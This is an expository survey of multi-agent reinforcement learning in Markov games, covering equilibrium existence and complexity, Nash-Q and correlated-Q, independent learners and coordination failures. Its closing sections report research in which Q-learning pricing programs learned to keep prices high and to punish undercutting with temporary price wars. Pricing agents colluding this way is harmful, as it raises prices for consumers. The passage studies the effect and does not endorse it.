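Approximation is still easy when γ is fixed. Each sweep of value iteration solves one linear program per state and multiplies the error by at most γ. Approximation becomes difficult as γ approaches 1, or when the aim is a long-run average or the probability of reaching a goal. Near-optimal strategies for reaching a goal may need probabilities so small that writing them down takes exponentially many digits. A proof that lists such a strategy would be too long to check in polynomial time.

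Asadi and Chatterjee show that, for every game of these kinds, a computer given a suitable certificate can verify approximate values in polynomial time. Earlier methods also needed the answer to an NP problem during the check. Deciding whether the value is clearly above or clearly below a threshold is therefore in both NP and coNP, as was already known for turn-based games before the recent algorithms. The result includes discounted games with γ extremely close to 1.

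Comparing the exact value with a threshold is harder, at least for long-run averages and for reaching a goal. Asadi and Chatterjee prove that this is at least as hard as deciding whether a short sequence of additions, subtractions and multiplications, starting from 1, ends in a positive number. Repeated squaring can make the numbers in such a sequence exponentially long, so writing them out to check the sign can take exponential time.

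## Agents with mixed interests: why no single Bellman operator works

The second user of the machine doesn't share the owner's income and gains nothing by reducing it, so neither the shared-reward equation nor Shapley's equation describes the two of them. Each agent instead has a Bellman optimality equation of its own. If the other agents follow stationary policies π₋ᵢ, the best values that agent i can achieve satisfy

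Vᵢ(s) = max over aᵢ of Σ π₋ᵢ(a₋ᵢ|s) [rᵢ(s,a) + γ Σₛ' P(s'|s,a) Vᵢ(s')],

where the first sum runs over the others' choices a₋ᵢ, and a is the resulting joint action. This is the optimality equation of agent i's induced MDP.

With n agents there are n such equations, and each depends on the other agents' policies. Stationary policies that are best responses to each other from every state form a stationary equilibrium, which economists call a Markov perfect equilibrium. If π₋ᵢ is fixed, the right-hand side of agent i's equation is a contraction, so the equation has a unique solution Vᵢ. But the policies must also be solved for, and Vᵢ does not determine πᵢ when several actions tie for best.

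The words "from every state" rule out solutions that rest on noncredible threats. Suppose the machine starts Worn, the owner never repairs it, and the second user plans to use it hard if it ever becomes Good. Neither can gain by changing policy alone, since repairing isn't worthwhile if the machine will then be used hard, and the second user never gets to act. But if the machine were Good and nobody would repair it, the second user would prefer gentle use. *On the Complexity of Computing Markov Perfect Equilibrium in General-Sum Stochastic Games* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2021) names the absence of such threats as a main attraction of stationary equilibria.

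### Why a stationary equilibrium exists

Fink and Takahashi each proved in 1964 that every discounted Markov game with finitely many states, actions and agents has a stationary equilibrium. Farina (2024), in *Markov (aka stochastic) games*, gives a short proof modelled on John Nash's for one-shot games. It defines a map from policies to policies:

1. For given policies of all agents, solve V = r + γPV for each agent. The resulting Vᵢ and Qᵢ change continuously with the policies.
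2. Compute the gain gᵢ(s,aᵢ) = max{0, Qᵢ(s,aᵢ) − Vᵢ(s)} from each action.
3. Shift probability towards actions with a positive gain, by replacing πᵢ(aᵢ|s) with [πᵢ(aᵢ|s) + gᵢ(s,aᵢ)] / [1 + G], where G is the sum of agent i's gains in state s.

The set of stationary policies is closed, bounded and convex, and the map is continuous and takes this set into itself. By Brouwer's fixed-point theorem, the map leaves at least one policy unchanged.

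At a fixed point of the map, all gains are zero. Vᵢ(s) is the average of agent i's action values under πᵢ, so some action the agent uses is worth no more than the average and has no gain. The map divides that action's probability by 1 + G, which leaves it unchanged only if G = 0. Since there are no gains in any state, Vᵢ solves the optimality equation of the induced MDP, so no policy of agent i does better, even one that uses the history.

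This proof gives no way of finding the fixed point. Repeatedly applying a contraction leads to its fixed point from any starting point, but repeatedly applying a map that is only continuous may not converge. For example, rotating a disc by ten degrees leaves its centre in place, but repeating the rotation never brings any other point closer to the centre. Searching a fine grid of policies would eventually find an approximate equilibrium, but the size of the grid grows exponentially with the number of probabilities to choose. Brouwer's theorem also doesn't limit the number of fixed points, so a game may have several equilibria with different values.

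### The equilibrium of the shared machine

The owner and the second user have four pairs of deterministic stationary policies. The table gives each pair's values at γ = 0.9 when the machine starts out Good.

| Owner in Worn | Second user in Good | Owner's value | Second user's value | Who gains by switching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repair | Gentle | 46.27 | 25.42 | Second user, to 29.07 |
| Repair | Hard | 22.33 | 29.07 | Owner, to 24.88 |
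| Run | Hard | 24.88 | 6.10 | Second user, to 10.71 |
| Run | Gentle | 34.29 | 10.71 | Owner, to 46.27 |

The switch in each row leads to the next row, and the switch in the last row leads back to the first, so no deterministic pair is an equilibrium. This check is impractical for larger games. Deng and colleagues cite a proof that deciding whether a pure equilibrium exists is PSPACE-hard, meaning at least as hard as every problem solvable with a polynomial amount of memory.

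Both agents must therefore randomise, and an agent randomises only between actions of equal value. As noted earlier, the owner does better by repairing only if the second user is gentle more than 5/27 of the time, so the owner is indifferent when the second user is hard with probability 22/27, or about 0.81. The owner's value is then 20 in Worn and 25.56 in Good.

Let U be the second user's value function. Hard use earns 2 more now and makes wear more likely by 0.6, so the two uses are equally good when

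2 = 0.9 × 0.6 × [U(Good) − U(Worn)].

The difference U(Good) − U(Worn) is then 3.70. Substituting it into the equation for gentle use gives U(Good) = 23.33 and U(Worn) = 19.63. While the machine is Worn, the second user earns nothing and waits for a repair. If the owner repairs with probability q, then

U(Worn) = 0.9 [U(Worn) + 3.70q],

which gives q = 53/90, or about 0.59.

The owner's two action values in Worn are both 20, so every repair probability gives the owner the same expected return. Only a probability of 53/90, however, keeps the second user indifferent. It can't be computed from the owner's Q-values alone, because it depends on the second user's rewards.

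Suppose the second user's reward for hard use rises from 5 to 5.5. The owner's equilibrium Q-values stay the same, but the owner must now repair only 41 percent of the time, and the second user's value U(Good) falls from 23.33 to 21.67. A higher reward cannot lower its recipient's value with one agent or with opposed rewards, where the operators are monotone. The contraction proofs for both cases relied on monotonicity, so they do not extend to equilibrium values in general.

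### Nash-Q

Several researchers tried to keep the form of Q-learning and change only the value that it assigns to the next state. For a joint action a, the general update is

Qᵢ(s,a) ← (1 − α) Qᵢ(s,a) + α [rᵢ + γ Wᵢ(s')],

where Wᵢ(s') is agent i's payoff in some solution of the stage game at s', with the current Q-values as payoffs. In minimax-Q, Wᵢ is the minimax value.

Junling Hu and Michael Wellman introduced Nash-Q in 1998 and published a revised convergence theorem in 2003. In their method, Wᵢ(s') is agent i's payoff in a Nash equilibrium of the stage game. To compute it, each agent needs everyone's Q-values, so it observes all agents' actions and rewards and keeps a Q-table for each agent.

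The convergence theorem requires the usual conditions of Q-learning and also restricts the stage games that arise during learning. Either all of them have a global optimum, a joint choice that gives every agent its highest payoff, or all of them have a saddle point, an equilibrium at which each agent does at least as well if the others deviate. The agents must also use these equilibria in their updates. If a game has several global optima, a given agent gets the same payoff at each of them, and the same is true of saddle points. Wᵢ then behaves like a maximum or a minimax value, and the contraction argument works again.

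These conditions are hard to guarantee because they apply to every intermediate set of estimates, not just the final one. Without them, a stage game may have several equilibria with different payoffs. If one equilibrium gives two agents payoffs of 2 and 1 and another gives them 1 and 2, each agent may update with the equilibrium it prefers, and their tables then no longer describe the same play. Hu and Wellman tested the method on two grid games that violated the conditions. Learning always converged in the game with a unique equilibrium Q-function, but sometimes failed to converge in the one with three.

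### Friend-or-foe Q

Littman's friend-or-foe Q-learning of 2001 avoids the choice between equilibria. Each agent keeps a table only for its own rewards and labels every other agent a friend or a foe. It assumes that friends will help to maximise its value and that foes will try to minimise it. If all the others are friends, the value of the next state is

Wᵢ(s') = maxₐ Qᵢ(s',a),

with the maximum over joint actions. With a single foe, Wᵢ(s') is the minimax value of agent i's own table.

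Both rules define contractions, so the method always converges under the usual conditions of Q-learning. But the limit gives equilibrium values only if the game has a suitable global optimum or saddle point. Otherwise, the agent has solved a problem in which the other agents' goals differ from their real ones.

On the shared machine, an owner who labels the second user a friend expects gentle use and always repairs, while one who labels the second user a foe expects hard use and never repairs. A second user who labels the owner a friend expects repairs and uses the machine hard, while one who labels the owner a foe expects no repairs and uses it gently. The four combinations of labels produce the four rows of the table above, none of which is an equilibrium. If both choose "friend", the owner expects 46.27 from a Good machine but gets 22.33.

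### Correlated-Q

Amy Greenwald and Keith Hall proposed correlated-Q in 2003. It replaces the Nash equilibrium of the stage game with a correlated equilibrium. In a correlated equilibrium, a mediator draws a joint action a with probability x(a) and tells each agent only its own part, and no agent gains by disobeying. For every recommended action aᵢ and every alternative b, this requires

Σ x(a) [Qᵢ(s',a) − Qᵢ(s',(b,a₋ᵢ))] ≥ 0,

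where the sum runs over the others' actions a₋ᵢ. The conditions are linear in x, so a linear program can find a solution. Finding a Nash equilibrium is generally much harder.

A stage game usually has many correlated equilibria, so the method also needs a rule for selecting one. Greenwald and Hall considered four rules, which maximise the sum of the payoffs, the smallest payoff, the largest payoff, or one particular agent's payoff. In a two-agent zero-sum game, every correlated equilibrium has the minimax value, so correlated-Q has the same guarantee as minimax-Q. For general rewards, Greenwald and Hall reported convergence in their experiments but had no theorem guaranteeing it.

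No equilibrium selection rule helps with the shared machine. Only one agent has a choice in each state, so in every Nash or correlated equilibrium of a stage game that agent takes its best action, which is unique unless there is a tie. Nash-Q and correlated-Q therefore make the same update. Without noise and with α = 1, this update is value iteration, which never converges here. When the values start at zero, the agents' choices follow this pattern from the fifth sweep on, repeating it every seven sweeps.

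| Sweep | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Owner in Worn | Run | Run | Repair | Repair | Run | Repair | Repair |
| Second user in Good | Hard | Gentle | Gentle | Hard | Gentle | Gentle | Hard |

When the owner's two actions are nearly tied, a tiny change in the estimates switches the choice from running to repairing. The owner's value hardly changes, because a maximum is continuous, but near the equilibrium values the second user's value of a Worn machine jumps from 17.67 to 21. An operator with such a jump cannot be a contraction, because contractions are continuous. With shared or opposed rewards, the other agent's value equals the chooser's or its negative, so it does not jump either.

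### Why Q-values cannot determine the equilibrium

Smaller step sizes may average out these swings, but even exact Q-values would not be enough to determine the equilibrium policy. Martin Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman proved this in 2005 with a class of turn-based games that have two agents, two states and no deterministic stationary equilibrium. For each game in the class, they constructed another with the same transitions but different rewards. The stationary equilibria of the two games have identical Q-values but different policies.

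The same construction works for the shared machine. Its equilibrium Q-values are as follows.

| State and action | Owner's Q | Second user's Q |
|---|---|---|
| Good, gentle use | 28.00 | 23.33 |
| Good, hard use | 25.00 | 23.33 |
| Worn, run | 20.00 | 17.67 |
| Worn, repair | 20.00 | 21.00 |

If the repair probability changes to, say, one half, the second user's value in Worn becomes the average of 17.67 and 21, which is 19.33 instead of 19.63. Each Q-value is a reward plus the discounted value of what follows, so a small change in the second user's rewards can offset the drop. With rewards of 3.05 for gentle use, 5.21 for hard use and 0.27 when a worn machine runs, every entry in the table stays the same and both agents remain indifferent.

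The owner must therefore repair with probability 53/90 on one machine and 1/2 on the other, although each agent's Q-values are the same for both machines. A method that computes the policy from the Q-values alone gives the same answer for both machines, so it is wrong for at least one. The rewards and transition probabilities contain the missing information. According to Deng and colleagues, the 2005 result means that value iteration methods cannot find stationary equilibria for general rewards.

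Zinkevich, Greenwald and Littman suggested reading the output of value iteration as a cyclic equilibrium, in which the agents repeat a fixed sequence of stationary policies and none gains by deviating at any point. The seven choices in the table of sweeps form such a sequence if the agents play them from right to left, because each sweep adds one step at the beginning of the game. In the limit, the values also repeat every seven sweeps, and each choice is the best one given the values at the next step of play.

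In this cycle a Good machine is worth between 33.4 and 36.7 to the owner and between 24.4 and 26.0 to the second user, depending on the point in the cycle. Both values are always higher than in the stationary equilibrium, where they are 25.56 for the owner and 23.33 for the second user. The agents need a common clock to follow the cycle. Zinkevich and colleagues proved that value iteration finds cyclic equilibria in their class of games, and it found them in nearly all of their randomly generated examples.

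### How hard stationary equilibria are to compute

PPAD is the class of search problems that reduce in polynomial time to End of the Line. In that problem, one is given the start of a path in an exponentially large graph made only of paths, cycles and isolated points, and must find any other end of a path. Another end always exists because the given path must stop somewhere, but no known algorithm finds one in polynomial time.

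Deng and colleagues proved that finding an approximate stationary Nash equilibrium is PPAD-complete, meaning that it belongs to PPAD and is as hard as any problem in it. The hardness follows from earlier work on one-shot games, which are Markov games with a single state and γ = 0. To show that the problem is still in PPAD with many states and a long future, they used a fixed-point map much like the one in the existence proof. An approximate fixed point of this map gives an approximate equilibrium, and a standard construction reduces the search for such a point to the problem End of the Line. Because finding an approximate equilibrium is in PPAD, it is unlikely to be NP-hard, since that would imply NP = coNP.

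Using a weaker kind of equilibrium does not avoid the difficulty if the equilibrium must be stationary. In a coarse correlated equilibrium, each agent decides in advance whether to follow the mediator or use its own policy. Linear programming finds one in polynomial time for one-shot games given as payoff tables. For Markov games, *Value-Set Iteration* (Gan and Majumdar, 2025) cites a 2023 proof by Constantinos Daskalakis, Noah Golowich and Kaiqing Zhang that computing a stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is PPAD-hard. This holds even with two agents, turn-based play, and a fixed discount factor and accuracy.

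The shared machine suggests why correlation doesn't help. Only one agent acts in each state, so a mediator with a stationary policy can only randomise that agent's action, which the agent could do itself. When the machine starts in Good, its only stationary coarse correlated equilibrium is therefore the Nash equilibrium already found.

### Letting policies depend on time or history

The hardness disappears if the game has a fixed number of steps H and policies may depend on the time left. Farina describes the method, backward induction, which starts by setting every agent's value after the last step to zero. Working from the last step to the first, it solves the stage game in each state using the values already found for the next step, and records each agent's payoff. If the solution is a correlated equilibrium, each stage game can be solved with one linear program, and the computation is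 polynomial in H and the numbers of states and joint actions.

Backward induction needs no contraction or fixed point, because each step uses values that are already final. In an infinite discounted game, stopping after H steps ignores only rewards with a total weight of γᴴ/(1 − γ), so the result is approximately an equilibrium of the infinite game, but it may be far from the best one. Gan and Majumdar give an example with γ = 2/3, in which two agents continue playing only as long as both cooperate. Permanent cooperation is an equilibrium of the infinite game and is worth 3 to each agent. In any finite version, defecting is better at the last step, therefore also at the step before, and so on back to the start, so the only equilibrium is for both to defect immediately.

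The shared machine also has an equilibrium that backward induction does not find. Suppose the owner can see how the second user treats the machine, and the two agree on gentle use and prompt repairs. After any violation, both switch to the stationary equilibrium forever. In Good, the second user gets 25.42 from gentle use and 23.33 from one hard use followed by the punishment. The owner of a Worn machine gets 38.64 by repairing it as agreed and 20 by running it. Neither gains by deviating, and the owner's value in Good is 46.27 instead of 25.56.

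Value-set iteration finds equilibria of this kind. It extends a fixed-point method that Murray and Gordon published in 2007. Classical value iteration keeps one number for each state, but a state may now have different values after different histories. Gan and Majumdar therefore keep, for every state, a set of lists with one value for each agent. A list v stays in the set for state s if there are a distribution over joint actions and promised continuation values that satisfy three conditions:

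1. The expected rewards plus the discounted promises add up to v.
2. No agent gains by ignoring its recommended action once, given what the agents have promised for that case.
3. Every promise belongs to the current set of the state that follows.

In the agreement about the machine, the promise is to continue the agreement after gentle use and to play the stationary equilibrium after hard use.

The operator on these sets is monotone, since larger sets allow more promises, but it is not a contraction. It can have several fixed points, so the result depends on the starting set. In the cooperation example, iteration that starts with only the list (0, 0) stays there. Gan and Majumdar start with a box that contains every possible value. The sets then shrink and converge to the largest fixed point, which contains exactly the values that correlated equilibria can achieve.

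An actual computation has to stop after finitely many sweeps and round the sets. The algorithm returns a policy worth at most ε less than the best correlated equilibrium, while letting agents gain up to δ by disobeying. For n agents, its running time is polynomial in the size of the game and in

(1/(εδ(1 − γ)))ⁿ⁺¹.

Gan and Majumdar also prove that the slack δ is necessary. Without it, even finding a policy within a constant factor of the best is NP-hard. Finding optimal stationary policies remains intractable even with both kinds of slack, so allowing more complicated policies makes the problem easier here.

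### Independent learners

Backward induction and value-set iteration both require knowledge of the game and a way to correlate actions. *Independent Reinforcement Learning in Discounted Markov Games* (Yorulmaz, Aydın and Başar, 2026) studies agents that have neither. Each agent sees only its own feedback, and the agents cannot communicate or share a source of randomness. The goal is for the uniform mixture of the policies they use over T episodes to form an approximate coarse correlated equilibrium. In such an equilibrium, no agent can gain much by switching to a single policy for all episodes, even one that uses the history within an episode.

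In one-shot games, each agent only needs to run a learning rule with vanishing regret. Markov games are harder because a different policy would lead an agent to different states, and how often it would reach them depends on the other agents' changing policies. Each agent therefore has to do well on decisions whose importance is hidden from it and keeps changing.

The algorithm keeps these shifts small by learning at different speeds for different steps of an episode. Policies for early steps change slowly, so the chances of reaching later states also change slowly, and policies for late steps can adapt quickly. With three-step episodes, the learning rates for the first, second and third steps are proportional to T^−0.7, T^−0.4 and T^−0.1, and the largest possible gain from deviating shrinks as T^−0.3. With H steps, it shrinks as T^(−3/(3H+1)), which is very slow for large H.

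With discounting, the agents need to learn only the first L steps of an infinite game to reach accuracy ε, where L grows as log(1/ε) for a fixed γ. The number of episodes needed is then roughly 1/ε raised to a multiple of log(1/ε), which is quasi-polynomial in 1/ε. If each agent sees only its own states, actions and costs, the result also requires exploration to reach every state often enough.

The guarantee requires far too many episodes to be practical. For two agents with two actions each, costs between 0 and 1, γ = 0.9 and ε = 0.1, the formula of Yorulmaz and colleagues gives L = 51 and more than 10⁴⁰⁰ episodes. In their experiments on four small games, the gain from deviating fell visibly within 1,000 episodes when agents received exact action values, so the bound is very loose for such games.

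A lower bound has also been proved. For every fixed rational γ and every polynomial limit on the number of policies in the mixture, there is an accuracy, shrinking polynomially with the size of the game, that no polynomial-time algorithm can guarantee. This holds even for a central algorithm that knows the whole game, as long as it outputs a list of policies in which the agents randomise independently.

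That restriction is essential. Backward induction finds approximate coarse correlated equilibria of discounted games in polynomial time, but it correlates the agents' actions anew at every step. The paper's conclusion omits the restriction and refers to computing coarse correlated equilibria in general, which is too strong.

The proof turns a one-shot game between two agents into a Markov game with about log N steps, where N is the number of actions. If the mixture contains only polynomially many policies, an agent can infer from the first few steps which one the other agent is following and exploit it. The mixture can therefore be an equilibrium only if the agent gains almost nothing by doing this, and in that case one can extract an approximate Nash equilibrium of the original game from the policies in the mixture. A fast algorithm for the Markov game would thus find approximate Nash equilibria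 faster than is believed possible.

### The assumption behind the lower bound

The last step needs a lower bound on the time it takes to find approximate Nash equilibria. Yorulmaz and colleagues take this bound from Aviad Rubinstein, who derived it from an assumption called "ETH for PPAD". Their version of the assumption is that solving End of the Line for circuits of size n takes time at least 2^(cn) for some constant c > 0.

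The name comes from the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which makes the same claim about 3-SAT with n variables. OpenAI refuted ETH in October 2026. In the post *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) on Computational Complexity, Fortnow gives the running time of the new algorithm as

2^O(n log log n / √log n),

apart from polynomial factors. The post discusses 3-SAT and several NP problems but not PPAD.

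Whether the result carries over to another problem depends on how many variables its translation into 3-SAT needs. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) points out that the speed-up disappears if a problem of size n needs on the order of n log n variables. For End of the Line, the usual translation of a circuit into a formula adds about one variable per gate, so the number of variables should be proportional to n. By this reasoning, the assumption as Yorulmaz and colleagues state it fails together with ETH.

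*Hardness Amplification for Approximate Nash Equilibrium with Constantly Many Players* (2026) follows Rubinstein in assuming a weaker form, that End of the Line takes time 2^Ω̃(n), where the tilde allows the exponent to be smaller than n by a power of log n. The new algorithm does not contradict this form because it saves only about √log n in the exponent.

The weaker form is enough for the limit on Nash equilibria. *Settling the Complexity of Approximate Two-Player Nash Equilibria* (2017) explains that the reduction turns a problem of size n into a game of size N, roughly 2^√n. A running time of 2ⁿ then corresponds to N^(log N). Dividing the n in that running time by a power of log n divides the exponent log N only by a power of log log N, so the exponent still grows without bound. The lower bound of Yorulmaz and colleagues should therefore still hold under the weaker assumption.

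That assumption is unproved. Researchers who relied on ETH are similarly falling back on a hypothesis about 3-SAT called weak ETH. *Inapproximability of Euclidean Steiner Tree* (2026) notes that theorists still disagree about whether weak ETH is reasonable.

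## What happens when several agents learn at once

An agent faces an induced MDP only while the other agents keep their policies fixed. Garrido-Merchán therefore treats the idea that an independent learner faces an MDP as only an analogy, which is exact when the other agents' policies are fixed but false when those agents are also learning.

Let π₋ᵢ,ₜ be the other agents' policies at step t. The transition probabilities and rewards that agent i faces now depend on t:

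P̄ₜ(s'|s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ,ₜ(a₋ᵢ|s) P(s'|s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

r̄ₜ(s,aᵢ) = Σ π₋ᵢ,ₜ(a₋ᵢ|s) rᵢ(s,aᵢ,a₋ᵢ),

where both sums run over a₋ᵢ. The Bellman operator also depends on t:

(TₜV)(s) = max over aᵢ of [r̄ₜ(s,aᵢ) + γ Σₛ' P̄ₜ(s'|s,aᵢ) V(s')].

Each Tₜ is still a contraction with factor γ and has exactly one fixed point, Vₜ*. Agent i's updates move its estimates towards Vₜ*, but the other agents' learning moves Vₜ* at the same time. This breaks the third condition of the Q-learning theorem, which requires that the transition probabilities and expected rewards never change.

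The change is also partly a response to the agent's own behaviour. *Solipsistic Superintelligence is Unlikely to be Cooperative* (Trivedi, Jaques and colleagues, 2026) calls this endogenous non-stationarity, and points out that exploiting a regularity in others' behaviour gives them a reason to change it. The second user, for example, reacts to the owner's repairs. If the machine wore out faster in winter, its transition probabilities would also change, but that change would not be a response to the repairs.

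### How far the estimates lag behind

Suppose that agent i makes one sweep of value iteration per step, Vₜ₊₁ = TₜVₜ, and that the fixed point never moves by more than Δ in a step. The sweep multiplies the distance to the old fixed point by at most γ, and the new fixed point is at most Δ away from the old one, so

‖Vₜ₊₁ − V*ₜ₊₁‖ ≤ γ‖Vₜ − V*ₜ‖ + Δ.

In the long run, the error is at most Δ/(1 − γ).

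The size of Δ depends on how fast the others change. Suppose that, in every state, the absolute changes in the probabilities of their joint actions add up to at most ε per step, and that agent i's rewards span a range of width R. With given continuation values, the payoffs of different joint actions differ by at most R/(1 − γ), so the change in probabilities alters their average by at most ε/2 times that amount. As in the simulation lemma, the effect on later steps adds another factor of 1/(1 − γ):

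Δ ≤ εR / (2(1 − γ)²).

The long-run error is therefore at most εR/(2(1 − γ)³).

On the shared machine at γ = 0.9, suppose the second user's probability of gentle use drifts by at most 0.01 per step. Then ε = 0.02 and R = 9 for the owner, and the bound is 90, which is no better than the bound given by the range of the rewards alone. But the owner's optimal values actually change by at most 0.35 per step, so the estimates stay within about 3.5 of them.

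A learner that moves only a fraction α of the way towards each target lags further behind. Without sampling noise, its long-run error is at most Δ/(α(1 − γ)), or about 35 for α = 0.1. In Q-learning, α must shrink to zero for the noise to average out. The lag then disappears only if the other agents' changes shrink faster than α.

Agents that act greedily change their policies abruptly. When two of the second user's estimates cross, its policy can switch from gentle to hard use in a single step, which lowers the owner's optimal value of a Good machine from 46.27 to 24.88. An owner who knew the new probabilities would still need up to 30 sweeps to get within 1 of the new values, and the second user might switch again before then.

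### Best responses that go in circles

Suppose the owner and the second user take turns learning, and each learns an exact best response while the other keeps its policy fixed. They then keep cycling through the four pairs of deterministic policies compared earlier, none of which is an equilibrium. When the second user is gentle, the owner repairs the machine, and the second user then switches to hard use. The owner responds by no longer repairing, because running a Worn machine forever is worth 20, while repairing it once more and then never again is worth 19.39. Without repairs, the second user becomes gentle again to make the only Good period last longer.

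Each switch helps the agent that makes it but can lower the other agent's value. The switch to hard use cuts the owner's value in Good from 46.27 to 22.33, and the owner's decision to stop repairing cuts the second user's value from 29.07 to 6.10. The agents could therefore return to an earlier policy, as could also happen with policy iteration in zero-sum games.

The cycle persists with smaller steps. The owner gains from repairing more often whenever the probability of hard use is below 22/27, and the second user gains from hard use whenever the probability of repair is above 53/90. If both adjust gradually in the direction that benefits them, the probability of hard use rises until it passes 22/27, the probability of repair then falls until it drops below 53/90, hard use then decreases, and so on around the equilibrium.

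Learning from experience can also stall partway around the cycle. Once the owner stops repairing, the machine stays Worn and the second user has nothing to decide. The second user can then learn the advantage of gentle use only if the owner occasionally repairs the machine as an experiment.

### Missing the best joint action

Agents with shared rewards have no conflict to drive such a cycle, but they can settle on the wrong joint action. *The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) demonstrated this with single-state games. In the climbing game, the first agent chooses a row of the table, the second chooses a column, and both receive the payoff in that cell.

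| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 11 | −30 | 0 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 |

The best joint action is (a, a). An independent learner sees only its own action and the reward, so it estimates each action's average reward over the other agent's choices. If the second agent is still choosing at random, the first agent's averages are −6.33 for a, −5.67 for b and 1.67 for c. Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat (2012), in *Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games*, use these numbers to explain why the best equilibrium is hard to find. If the second agent divides its other choices equally between b and c, it must choose a more than 61 percent of the time before a becomes the first agent's best choice.

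In the run that Claus and Boutilier describe, the agents first settled on (c, c), which gives a reward of 5. One agent then learned that playing b against c gives 6, and the other also switched to b, which raised the reward to 7. They stayed at (b, b) because the reward is −30 if one agent switches to a while the other plays b.

The penalty game has two equally good joint actions and a safe alternative:

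| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | 10 | 0 | k |
| b | 0 | 2 | 0 |
| c | k | 0 | 10 |

Against a partner who chooses at random, b has the highest average payoff whenever the penalty k is below −8. Claus and Boutilier found that larger penalties made the agents less likely to reach a payoff of 10, and considered a payoff of 2 almost certain at k = −100.

Matignon and colleagues got much better results in the same game with a carefully tuned exploration schedule. Their independent Q-learners reached an optimal joint action in 97 percent of 500 trials at k = −100, but in only 16 percent of trials in the climbing game. Changing one setting of the schedule could make coordination fail. Good coordination in one experiment is therefore weak evidence that agents using the same algorithm will coordinate in another game or with other settings.

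Seeing the partner's actions helped less than one might expect. Claus and Boutilier also tested joint-action learners, which estimate a value for every pair of actions and count how often the partner takes each action. These agents learn that (a, a) gives a reward of 11, but they choose an action by averaging over the partner's past behaviour, which produces nearly the same misleading values as before.

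Claus and Boutilier argued that both kinds of learner almost surely reach some equilibrium in these repeated games if they reduce exploration in a suitable way. That equilibrium may not be the best one. Garrido-Merchán lists the related result that noisy independent learning tends to select the equilibrium that is safer when the partner is unpredictable, even if another would give every agent a higher reward.

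### Exploration by others looks like noise

If each of n agents explores with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability

1 − (1 − ε)ⁿ.

If each agent explores independently with probability ε = 0.1, the probability that at least one explores on a given step is 19 percent for two agents and 88 percent for twenty. When an independent learner receives an unusual reward, it can't distinguish between another agent's exploration, a lasting change in that agent's policy and randomness in the environment as the cause.

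Suppose two agents have found (a, a) in the climbing game and both estimate its value at 11. One of them tries b once, and both receive −30. With a step size of 0.5, the other agent's estimate for a falls to −9.5, so that agent abandons a. Its partner then stops receiving 11 for a and may abandon it too. Matignon and colleagues call this instability the alter-exploration problem. With a step size of 0.1, the estimate falls only to 6.9 and both agents keep playing a. But a small step size also makes an agent slower to react when its partner's policy really has changed.

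### Replay data from former partners

When several agents learn, the old transitions in a replay buffer record how partners used to behave. Suppose the owner's buffer holds the latest million runs of a Good machine, all under gentle use, when the second user switches permanently to hard use. If the share of new runs in the buffer is x, the wear probability estimated from the buffer is 0.2 + 0.6x. The owner should stop repairing once the true wear probability exceeds 31/45, but the estimate passes that threshold only when x exceeds 22/27. The owner will therefore keep repairing for about another 815,000 runs. During that time, a Worn machine is worth 17.09 under the owner's policy, instead of the 20 available without repairs.

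Sampling from the replay buffer makes a partner who was gentle first and hard later look like one who randomises between the two. Training on more samples from the buffer makes the agent more certain of the wrong probabilities. Jakob Foerster and colleagues switched off replay for this reason in a 2016 study of agents that learned to communicate.

### Pricing by independent Q-learners

The most closely studied case of independent learners with mixed interests comes from economics. *Artificial Intelligence, Algorithmic Pricing, and Collusion* (Calvano, Calzolari and colleagues, 2020) tests whether Q-learning programs that set prices in a simulated market learn to keep them high without communicating.

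In the main experiment, two firms with a unit cost of 1 choose simultaneously from 15 prices. A firm sells more if it lowers its price while its competitor's price stays the same. In the equilibrium of the one-shot game, both firms charge about 1.47, while a monopolist that owned both would charge about 1.92. The state is the pair of prices from the previous period, so there are 225 states and each program keeps a table of 3,375 Q-values. The discount factor is 0.95. The programs choose prices at random at first, and the probability of a random choice shrinks exponentially with time. A session ends when neither program's greedy policy has changed for 100,000 periods, and each experiment consists of 1,000 sessions.

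Calvano and colleagues stress that convergence is not guaranteed here, because each program's learning and exploration change the problem that the other faces. Nearly all sessions still converged, taking an average of 850,000 periods at the midpoint of the settings they tried. By then, the programs had almost stopped exploring, with only about a 0.02 percent probability of choosing a random price, so the environment had become stationary.

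Calvano and colleagues measured the profit gain, which is 0 percent at the one-shot equilibrium and 100 percent at the monopoly outcome, and found an average of 85 percent. Each firm earned about 0.32 per period, compared with 0.22 in the one-shot equilibrium and 0.34 under monopoly.

| Change to the main experiment | Average profit gain |
|---|---|
| None | 85% |
| Three firms | 64% |
| Four firms | 56% |
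| 100 prices instead of 15 | 70% |
| One firm enters and leaves at random | Below 60% |
| Discount factor of 0.35 | 16% |

The low gain at a discount factor of 0.35 suggests that high prices were not only a learning error, because there is no obvious reason for such an error to depend on how much future profits count. Programs with no memory of past prices also earned little more than the one-shot profit.

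To see what kept prices high, Calvano and colleagues forced one program to cut its price for a single period after learning had ended. The other program cut its price in response, and both usually returned to their old prices within five to seven periods. At a common price of 1.78, each firm earns about 0.323 per period. A firm that cuts its price to about 1.60 earns 0.355 for one period, but its profit falls to 0.250 if both firms then charge 1.54. In more than 95 percent of cases, the forced cut reduced total discounted profit. Calvano and colleagues concluded that the programs had learned to collude and to punish undercutting with a temporary price war.

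### Disputes over the pricing results

Calvano and colleagues raised the objection in their 2020 paper that the programs learn slowly. At one price change per hour, a million periods would take 114 years. They replied that profits start to rise long before learning ends and that firms could train their programs in advance, but acknowledged that advance training transfers poorly. When they paired programs from different sessions, the profit gain at first fell from 85 to about 20 percent, although the new pairs then relearned high prices in less than a tenth of the original time. Faster algorithms have since weakened the objection. *Convergence to collusion in algorithmic pricing* (2026) reports that a more advanced method, average-reward soft actor-critic, learned collusive prices much faster in some of its runs, with each firm's policy a best response to the other's.

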